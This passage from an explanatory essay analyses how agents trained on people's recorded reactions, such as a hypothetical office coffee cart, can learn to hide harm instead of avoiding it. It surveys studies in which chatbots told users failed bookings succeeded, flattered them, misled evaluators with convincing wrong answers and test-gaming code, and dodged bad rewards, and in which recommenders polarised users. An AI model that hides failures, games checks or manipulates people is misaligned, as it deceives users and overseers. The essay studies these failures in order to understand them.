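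A more recent study of the platform, now called X, suggests where some of the gap comes from. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Posts from accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well (0.302). The posts the algorithm amplified from those accounts ran slightly against their values (−0.150).

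| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People seem to like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm that counts angry replies as interest will show people more posts that anger them. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, amplification was again clearly misaligned for Democrats (−0.199) but very slightly aligned for Republicans (0.037).

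In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own news feeds. These feeds had less in common with a feed designed to maximise engagement than random feeds did. Unlike in the Twitter study, choosing their own news did not noticeably reduce how much people saw from the other political side.

Platforms have begun to use surveys to correct for this. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen users how well a video matched their interests. Judging by the answers, the company's earlier rules were right about only 48.3% of the videos they classed as interesting to a user. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. It used existing predictions of likes and other engagement as inputs, so the behavioural data were still useful once there were survey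 answers to interpret them by. In a test with more than 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Surveys have the same problem, because some users don't answer them. In *Retentive Relevance*, also from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. They estimated each user's chance of answering from age, region, time on the platform and past activity, and weighted the answers accordingly. The answers had little statistical overlap with likes, shares or watch time. Adding the answers to a model raised its accuracy from 78% to 83% at predicting whether someone would return the next day. Asking whether the video had been worth the person's time made no significant difference to the prediction.

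A platform earns money when people come back, so it has reason to prefer the question that predicts their return over the one about whether their time was well spent. An office that copies the method to survey people about its cart could similarly ask whether they would order from it again, and learn nothing about the people who have to jump out of its way.

### People who show little

On X, the same signal served one group of users worse than another. Facial reactions are likely to have this problem to a greater degree, because a person's display probability is itself a product of several others:

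d = P(camera sees the face) × P(person shows a reaction) × P(software recognises it)

Suppose these are 90%, 70% and 80% for one employee, which gives a display probability of about 50%. A more reserved colleague is half as likely to show a reaction, and his mask halves the software's chance of recognising one. His display probability is 90% × 35% × 40%, or about 13%. A recorded frown therefore represents about two harms if it comes from the first employee and about eight if it comes from her colleague.

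Camera height and angle can hide people's faces, as masks do. A camera mounted for standing adults may capture only the top of a wheelchair user's head, and it may never capture the face of someone who always works facing the wall.

People also differ greatly in how much they show their reactions, as did the people who taught a robot to dance. Some of this comes from temperament and some depends on who else is present, as with the hallway coffee robot. Culture matters too, since people learn when it is acceptable to scowl at a stranger or complain in front of a manager. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the face, and facial paralysis can prevent a frown. Showing less for any of these reasons does not mean a person minds hot coffee less.

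The software also introduces differences between people. Both the detector that Bremers and colleagues trained on bystanders' faces and the brain-signal decoder that Kim and colleagues used worked much better on some people than on others. Datasets with a few dozen people are too small to show whether such gaps follow skin colour, age or gender, so a good average score doesn't show that a detector works equally well for everyone. The software can also mistake someone's resting face for a scowl, and the cart may then learn not to bring coffee to her desk.

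An agent that minimises average recorded reactions will use these differences, even if nobody designed it to. Suppose the cart has to squeeze between two people in a narrow corridor. It can make either of them step aside, or share the inconvenience between them. The first person has a display probability of 60% and the second 15%. If x is the first person's share, the second person's is 1 − x. Discomfort rises with the square of the share, because a small step is easy and pressing yourself against a wall is not. The expected number of recorded reactions is then proportional to

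0.6x² + 0.15(1 − x)²

This is lowest when x is 0.15 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.2.

| | Equal shares | Fewest recorded reactions |
|---|---|---|
| First person's discomfort | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Second person's discomfort | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Total discomfort | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Recorded reactions | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Recorded reactions fall by 36%, but total discomfort rises by 36%, and the quieter person now bears 16 times as much discomfort as the other. This happens even though the calculation uses no information about who the two people are. An engineer looking only at the recorded reactions would see a clear improvement.

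### Correcting for individuals

To restore equal shares, the cart has to divide each person's reactions by that person's own display probability. Dividing everyone's reactions by the same average display probability would only multiply the whole expression by a constant, so the best split would stay the same.

A person's display probability is difficult to measure. To estimate a probability of 15% with a standard error of 5 points, the cart would need about 50 occasions on which it was known to have harmed that person. It would also have to recognise them each time, which an office may reasonably refuse to allow.

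Pooling people into groups needs less data. Meta did something similar when it used age and region to estimate how likely people were to answer a survey. But the cart would have to classify people by culture or disability from their appearance, and it would still undercount the reactions of a reserved person in an expressive group. The groups also have to include people like those the cart meets. Most of the observers who trained EMPATHIC were computer science students, whose facial reactions may not reliably predict those of a 70-year-old visitor.

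Another option is to compare each reaction with the person's usual behaviour. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* compares each watch time with the same user's other watch times and with other people's watch times for the same video. With a similar correction, a slight frown from someone who rarely frowns would count for a lot. This is probably the most practical of these corrections, but it can't help someone who shows nothing. It also has a flaw that matters more for harm than for videos. If the cart blocks a man's way every morning and he scowls every time, scowling is his usual behaviour, and no single morning stands out. The comparison works only if the baseline includes times when the cart was not bothering him.

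A designer might instead try to protect the worst-off person by minimising the larger of the two recorded reaction rates. In the narrow corridor, this gives the first person a third of the inconvenience and the second two thirds. Both then produce the same number of recorded reactions, but the second feels four times as much discomfort.

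## Why hiding harm can earn more reward than avoiding it

The office cart's route and manner also change the display probability, which corrections for missing reactions treat as a fixed quantity for engineers to estimate. If the cart's reward depends on recorded reactions, training may therefore reduce the display probability instead of the harm. This is suppression, which means reducing recorded negative reactions without reducing the harm that would cause them.

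### Two paths to a lower penalty

The cart's actions affect its penalty along two causal paths:

- action → harm → recorded reaction → penalty
- action → chance that a harm produces a recorded reaction → recorded reaction → penalty

Its designers want training to use only the path through harm. Let h be the probability that a trip harms someone, d the display probability, k the penalty for each recorded reaction, and c any other cost of the behaviour, such as lost time. If there are no false alarms, the average total per trip is

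khd + c

and training makes this total as small as possible. Because the formula multiplies h by d, halving either one has the same effect. With a penalty of 10, a harm probability of 0.20 and a display probability of 0.8, the cart pays 1.6 per trip. Halving the harm brings this down to 0.8 and spares ten people in every hundred trips. Halving the display probability also brings it down to 0.8, and spares nobody.

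Carts that do the most harm gain the most from hiding. Cutting the display probability from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the average penalty per trip by 1.4 if the cart harms someone on 20% of trips, but by only 0.35 if it does so on 5%. Because of false alarms, even a harmless cart can gain from hiding. If 5% of the people it passes frown at something else and the cart records it, the cart loses 0.5 reward per trip despite harming no one, and it can avoid most of that loss by staying out of sight.

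Suppression can take several forms. The cart might have fewer or more distracted onlookers, so nobody notices what it did. It might be so charming that people let a mistake pass. People might come to expect so little of it that a splash no longer surprises them. It might also spend its time among unusually tolerant people. None of this involves interfering with the camera or the software.

### Careful driving against hiding

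Suppose the cart can carry on as before, drive carefully, or hide its mistakes. Careful driving cuts the probability of harm to 0.05 but lowers the reward by 0.8 per trip because of lost time. Hiding mistakes leaves the probability of harm at 0.20, cuts the display probability to 0.1, and lowers the reward by 0.3. The penalty is 10 per recorded reaction.

| | Harm | Display probability | Other cost | Total from recorded reactions | Total if every harm counted |
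|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Careful driving | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Suppression | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The cart learns to hide its mistakes, which is the worst of the three options because it harms as many people as before and also uses 0.3 per trip to hide the harm. An office manager would probably make the same choice from the cart's records, because they show 16 reactions per hundred trips for unchanged driving, 4 for careful driving and 2 for hiding mistakes.

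Hiding also removes the incentive to take care. When people can see the cart, careful driving avoids 1.2 in penalties and gives up 0.8 in reward, so it is worthwhile. Once the display probability has fallen to 0.1, careful driving avoids only 0.15 in penalties, which is less than the 0.8 it gives up.

### Why a larger penalty may not help

The obvious response is to penalise reactions more heavily. Let h₀ and d₀ be the harm and display probability of unchanged driving, h₁ the harm under careful driving, and d₁ the display probability under suppression. The cart prefers suppression to careful driving when

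kh₀d₁ + cost of hiding < kh₁d₀ + cost of care

or, rearranged,

k(h₀d₁ − h₁d₀) < cost of care − cost of hiding

With the numbers above, this is k(0.02 − 0.04) < 0.5. The left side is negative for every positive penalty, so no penalty makes careful driving the better choice. A penalty of 1,000 gives careful driving a total of 40.8 and suppression 20.3, which widens the gap in suppression's favor. A very small penalty doesn't help either, because below about 2.1 the cart does best by not changing its behavior.

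If suppression only cuts the display probability to 0.3, the condition becomes k(0.06 − 0.04) < 0.5. The cart then still hides its mistakes at a penalty of 10, but any penalty above 25 makes it drive carefully. This threshold rises quickly as hiding gets more effective, to 50 at a display probability of 0.25 and 250 at 0.21. At 0.2 or below, no penalty is large enough.

When the penalty is very large, the other costs hardly matter, and the cart prefers suppression if

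d₁ / d₀ < h₁ / h₀

Careful driving cuts harm to a quarter of its former level, while suppression makes bystanders an eighth as likely to show a reaction. A large penalty therefore works only if the cart is better at avoiding harm than at hiding it.

A larger penalty can even make a careful cart start hiding its mistakes. Suppose hiding reduces reward by 1.1 instead of 0.3, and the display probability is again 0.1. At a penalty of 10, the total loss is 1.2 for careful driving and 1.3 for hiding, so the cart drives carefully. At a penalty of 20, the losses are 1.6 and 1.5, so it switches to hiding.

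Economists have studied the same problem in law enforcement. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) models offenders who can spend money to reduce their chances of being caught and fined, and finds that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best. Langlais's *Detection avoidance and deterrence* extends the model and finds that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests. Fewer arrests, like fewer recorded scowls, are therefore weak evidence that people are suffering less harm.

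A fourth option is for the cart to drive carefully and hide any remaining mistakes. If the two reductions in reward simply add up to 1.1 (0.8 + 0.3), this combination earns more than hiding alone when the penalty is above about 53. Fewer people then get splashed, but the engineers lose most of the reactions they could have used to detect the remaining splashes.

### What the theory proves

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such problems with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from an agent's decisions, through whatever they affect, to its reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the function's input. The first kind includes feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the feedback used to train the reward function. The cart could do either by keeping people's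 faces out of view. This distorts the function's input if the software computes rewards live from faces, or the training feedback if the software uses recorded reactions to train a model that scores later trips.

In one example, an agent in a small grid world earns points for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can also cover its view with fake diamonds, like taping pictures to its camera lens. It scores highest by covering its view and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

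Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have a reason to tamper. If a diagram has no path from an action through the feedback to the reward, the agent can't gain anything by influencing the feedback. But a path doesn't prove that the agent will gain, because the effect may be too weak or may lose the agent more reward than it gains. Whether the cart would gain depends on the probabilities and reward losses in the condition above.

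They also consider agents that use feedback as evidence about a reward function they cannot influence. Under certain assumptions, such an agent would influence the feedback only to make it more informative, so it gains nothing by keeping people quiet. But this protection fails if the agent's observation function is wrong, as with the cart that passed behind people.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a broader problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning to predict better, or by driving away unpredictable readers and altering the interests of those who stay. Similarly, a cart could drive away the people who scowl most and get everyone else used to being splashed. Such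 shifts can also be good, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the crash it predicted. Krueger and colleagues support their argument with simulations, not a general theorem about when learners exploit such shifts.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proving that training can teach an agent to hide its failures. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback in which a person compares pairs of an agent's attempts and software infers a reward function from the choices. The person sees only part of each attempt and guesses the rest, but the software interprets the choices as if the person had seen everything. Training therefore favours attempts that look good. In one example, an assistant installs programs and can hide error messages. If the person rarely suspects that a log without error messages conceals a failure,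 the assistant learns to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, both relative to a truly optimal policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the person overestimates the policy more, on average, and it looks better to them.
- Overjustification: the person underestimates the policy less, but its real performance is worse. An example is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

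The theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and looks better than the one that is, it must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Suppression in the cart example meets the definition of deceptive inflation, which doesn't require any intention to mislead. Careful driving looks 0.1 better than it is (1.2 instead of 1.3), while suppression looks 1.8 better (0.5 instead of 2.3). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the extra error in its favour is at least as large as its true loss. Here the extra error is 1.7 (1.8 − 0.1) and the true loss is 1.0 (2.3 − 1.3), so suppression looks better by 0.7.

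Modelling the person's limited view helps, but Lang and colleagues prove that some ambiguity about what the person values can remain even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of what they believe. If two outcomes always look the same to the person, their choices reveal at most an average of the two values. The software could then assign a very high value to the hidden failure or the hidden success without contradicting the feedback.

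The theorems do not transfer directly to bystanders, because the person in Lang and colleagues' model does not know what happened. A man with coffee on his sleeve does know, but the cart records only part of his opinion. The same logic applies if the cart's software treats that record as his complete opinion, but this extends the theorems. They fit the case of a puddle by the lift that nobody has seen yet better.

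*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, any question-answering agent that is robustly capable, in the paper's sense, learns to reproduce the evaluator's judgement instead of the truth. If the evaluator relies on a camera that never sees behind the cart, its mistakes follow a pattern that is very easy to learn.

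### When calming people is a real benefit

Fewer complaints can be a real improvement even if nothing else changes, because sometimes the annoyance is the harm. The New York Times' *Why Waiting Is Torture* describes a Houston airport where passengers complained about waiting for their luggage. The airport hired more baggage handlers and cut the average wait to eight minutes, but the complaints continued. Passengers spent one of those minutes walking and the other seven standing around. According to Matador Network, the airport then moved the baggage claim farther away so that people spent the time walking, and one account says complaints fell to zero. Retellings disagree about the numbers.

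The longer walk did not get anyone their luggage sooner, so the airport only hid any harm from lost time. It did remove most of the boredom of standing at an empty carousel, except for passengers who find walking difficult.

Most harms include both upset and other damage. Suppose that a splash does someone 10 points of harm, 3 for being upset and 7 for the wet sleeve and the time it takes to dry. If a friendly manner adds 0.3 points per trip to the cart's total but removes all the upset, the real total falls from 2.0 to 0.2 × 7 + 0.3 = 1.7. That is an improvement, but careful driving still does better at 1.3. Calming people beats careful driving only if the upset makes up more than half of the harm. The recorded reactions can't show whether it does, because if the friendly manner cuts the display probability to 0.1, the cart's recorded total is 0.5 whether the upset was all of the harm or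 none of it.

It is also unclear who should judge the result when an agent changes what people object to. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Because its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it learns to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits. She ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

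Office workers whose sleeves the cart has splashed every month for a year may sincerely stop minding. Their later opinion deserves some weight, but the cart should get little credit for it if the splashes wore them down.

A less visible agent isn't necessarily hiding harm. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes take actions that give the person less information. One possible reason is that the person makes more mistakes when they have to consider everything at once. A cart that avoids the busiest corridor at lunchtime may likewise be sparing people trouble. It is suppressing reactions if it draws fewer of them without causing less harm.

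### Apology as repair and as suppression

An apology can help repair a harm or merely quieten the person who suffered it. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems and lists twelve components of an apology. It illustrates them with a waiter who, distracted by a phone, spills hot coffee on a customer's book. The waiter says sorry, admits carelessness, expresses regret and asks for forgiveness. The waiter also offers to replace the book, resolves to keep the phone away in future, and then does both.

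Replacing the book makes up for part of the loss, and putting the phone away makes another spill less likely. Expressing regret mainly affects how the customer feels, which has some value, and an honest explanation can also help the customer decide how far to trust the waiter. But if a cart's reward depends only on recorded reactions, training will favour the easiest way to stop the scowl, such as apologising instead of having the shirt dry-cleaned.

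*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) recommends that robots able to detect their errors from people's reactions also take the initiative to reduce the errors' negative effects, for example by asking questions. This is sensible advice for helping users, but if the same reactions also serve as the robot's reward, training will favour softening people's reactions to a mistake over preventing it whenever softening them is easier.

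Fortunately, apologies alone don't work especially well. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers who had had late rides. An email apology without compensation had little effect on later spending and sometimes reduced it. Adding a $5 coupon increased spending, even after subtracting its cost, and the benefit was still detectable three months later. Repeated apologies could do more damage than fewer, particularly if they promised that the company would do better. In Halperin and colleagues' model, an apology has to involve a sacrifice to be informative, since otherwise unreliable companies would apologise as readily as reliable ones.

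The coupon at least compensated the customer. But the researchers measured success by spending, which a company can win back without making its rides more punctual.

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a study in which no repair strategy fully restored people's belief in a robot's ability or integrity after three violations of trust. Broken promises can reduce trust in a robot more than simpler apologies that fail, according to research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test whether a joke helps after a minor error and backfires after a serious one.

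These limits protect people less than they seem to. A cart in a building with many visitors can apologise to somebody new every time, so its apologies may not lose their effect. People who have lost trust in a robot also don't necessarily complain more. Customers of the hallway coffee robot often stopped watching after repeated errors. A cart that everyone has lost patience with might therefore record fewer reactions than one that people still expect to behave well.

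### Hiding without a plan

A robot can learn suppression by trial and error even if it is too simple to scheme against the people around it, as many robots probably are. Suppose the cart tries each of the three options above for 100 trips and then adopts the one with the lowest average total. It will choose suppression more than 99% of the time. It needs no concept of a camera, an onlooker or a secret, because it only compares three averages. The cart that preferred the route behind the desks also only needed to compare averages.

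Krueger and colleagues found that learners designed to ignore the future can still learn to exploit their influence on it. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating makes the next round worth one point more. An agent that maximizes only its score in the current round should defect, and the simplest learners almost always did.

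The researchers then added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth of learners with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Large groups often learned to cooperate, although each learner still optimized only for the current round. Learners that happened to cooperate had better conditions later, so they scored well and were copied. Even without this selection, Q-learning mostly cooperated in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current move with rewards that came from earlier cooperation.

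A manufacturer could run a similar selection process by accident. Suppose it regularly updates its whole fleet with the settings of the carts that have the fewest recorded reactions. A cart that has driven away the people who complain, or gradually lowered everyone's expectations, will score well, and its settings will spread. This can happen even if no cart plans far ahead.

Trial and error can select only behaviour that an agent tries. A simple cart may easily happen upon a corridor where few people see it, but it is unlikely to discover a long sequence of small favours that makes people forgive a splash months later. A more capable agent could predict which mistakes will go unrecorded without trying them first. A robot's simplicity therefore limits the kinds of suppression it can learn but does not prevent suppression.

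## What systems trained on people's reactions have learned to do

The clearest cases of suppression come from language models, the systems behind chatbots, because researchers and companies already train them on how users respond. The same kind of training has also produced flattery and attempts to change what people want. An office cart suppresses reactions if it splashes people where its camera can't see them. It flatters people if it earns smiles by complimenting their shoes, regardless of how it drives. It changes what people want if it splashes them until they stop minding.

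### Chatbots that hide a failed booking

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and those like the badly rated ones less likely.

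In one task, the chatbot had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had not tried to book yet, or to discourage them from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This counts as suppression because the ratings improved while the users still had no booking.

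In other tasks, the chatbot learned to flatter users. It encouraged those who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, because they rated encouragement highly, and it agreed with people's political opinions however extreme they were. In another task, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot therefore learned to leave out the risks so that more users went ahead. This is closer than flattery to changing what people want, though Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic.

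The chatbot also learned to treat users differently. In the task about drugs and theft, the researchers reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement to 2%. The chatbot saw a short description of each user and learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A cart that recognised employees could similarly learn which ones never complain and behave worse around them, without its average record showing a problem.

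Safeguards only partly worked. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in safety training data, even as 75% of the data, did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging drug use and theft, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers picked situations where they expected trouble. The experiments therefore show that training can produce these behaviours, but not how often real people would reward them. The same limit applies to *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained models on feedback from simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales, votes and engagement rose, but the models also began to misdescribe products, use inflammatory rhetoric and make up facts.

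Like Lang and colleagues' theorems, the booking result applies better to an undiscovered puddle by the lift than to a splash. It also provides little evidence about slow strategies, such as building up goodwill over months, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

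### Wrong answers that people stop rejecting

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. Thirty-five people judged the answers about passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

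Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. Wen and colleagues also examined the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The number of errors in this set is constant, so any change in how many the evaluators rejected is a change in display probability. Wen and colleagues report how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, and the table converts this to how often they rejected them.

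| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers rejected before training | Wrong answers rejected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Passages, human judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

An engineer who counted rejections would see 26% to 44% fewer of them, with exactly as many errors as before.

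The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few simple tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

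Evaluators spent about as long on the new answers as on the old ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

This is strong evidence that training can lower the display probability of an error for real people, but the evaluators gave explicit feedback and took no part in the training. The programming reward also came close to specifying the flaw. The researchers noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. A robot is most likely to have this problem when somebody inspects its work in a hurry. For example, a cleaning robot might learn to clean only the parts of the floor its owner looks at.

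### Flattery in a released chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the chatbot's memory and newer training data. The company believes that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. It didn't publish a test of the ratings alone, so how much they contributed is unknown.

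Before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This was mainly flattery rather than suppression. Users who pressed thumbs-up presumably did like the replies, whereas a user whose booking failed would have objected had they known. A cart with a cheerful voice could likewise do well in a trial that only measured how much people liked it, but a compliment is unlikely to satisfy someone who has had coffee spilled on them.

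It's also unclear how reliably people reward *sycophancy*, the usual word in AI research for flattery and excessive agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that users rated a chatbot instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than an ordinary one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. So people may penalize bluntness in their ratings more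 reliably than they reward extra flattery.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, but well below average when the user's value judgements or actions had been affected. This may be because people find out when they have acted on bad advice, whereas a false belief feels the same as a true one. If so, ratings are a better signal of harms people notice, such as a splash, than of hazards nobody has noticed.

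### Training on ordinary use

Most people who use a chatbot never rate it, but they do complain, rephrase their request or ask for a correction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on such follow-up messages. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, wants only yes or no, and complains when the model answers with a whole sentence. The method shows the model the complaint and calculates how likely each word of the original answer would have been if the model had known about it:

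score of a word = log [P(word | conversation and follow-up) / P(word | conversation)]

If the word "water" had a probability of 0.60 before the complaint and 0.06 after it, its score is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, and training makes it less likely. The method uses the complaint as evidence about what the answer should have been, so it needs no fixed penalty for complaints. If a conversation ends without a follow-up, the last answer gets no score, so silence doesn't count as approval.

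Four models trained on 14,000 real conversations scored higher on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of another model. The smallest improved from 37.9 to 46.1, and the other three gained 0.9 to 2.6 points. All four also followed instructions slightly better, but the smallest model's score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

These are real benefits, but the new models had no opportunity to suppress anyone's reactions, because the conversations were old logs of people talking to other models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also found improvements from a fixed set of user conversations, and it argues that a model learning continuously from its own users would gain much more. Such learning would also let the model influence its feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using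 the content of people's follow-ups helped with short questions but not with longer and more complex ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained chatbots to give replies that users were likely to mark with a "Love" reaction, then compared three versions with live users on at least a million prompts each. Users left the reaction more often when training gave it more weight. But the version that gave it the most weight also started to end conversations for no reason, perhaps because people often leave a "Love" reaction when they say goodbye.

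The closest real case to a robot learning from bystanders is Composer, a model that writes and edits code in a tool called Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes collecting users' responses, turning them into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison run on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The drop in dissatisfied messages alone could have come from suppressing complaints. The rise in edits kept makes real improvement more likely, although an edit can also stay because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it.

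Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. It has to make a request in a valid format to read a file or run a command, and the engineers had been discarding examples with invalid requests. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. A task with an 80% chance of failure then has an average score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so an invalid request scores better. The users still didn't get what they asked for, but their dissatisfaction no longer reached the training data. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

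An office cart could learn the same trick if its engineers discarded every trip on which the camera saw no face. Discarding those trips biases the training data if the cart can affect whether the camera sees a face. The cart would then do best by staying out of view on trips likely to end in a splash.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It was avoiding the work rather than hiding mistakes, so this isn't suppression. A cart could similarly avoid splashing people by not delivering coffee. The engineers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

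Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when training on real users than in a simulation, because people who need to get something done will notice. That is reasonable for paying customers who can read the code, but less reassuring for bystanders, who may not know what the cart did and can't respond by cancelling a subscription.

### Recommenders that shift people's preferences

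Recommender systems can also get better reactions by making people easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns a reward for each click. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side make left-wing and right-wing users more attached to their own side, a simplified version of an effect that some studies of social media have found.

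The recommender used Q-learning and trained on five users with different views. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles. For the rest of the session, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to shift the centrist's views, since the simulation gave it no way to polarise them.

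The arithmetic for one of the users makes this strategy plausible. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses an average of 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. If this raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the simulation's maximum of 0.75, the last 15 articles would gain an average of 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 clicks.

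However, a much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck to whichever source had done best, scored about as well. The Q-learning recommender still settled on polarising people every time the researchers retrained it, so a learner may manipulate people even when this hardly improves its score.

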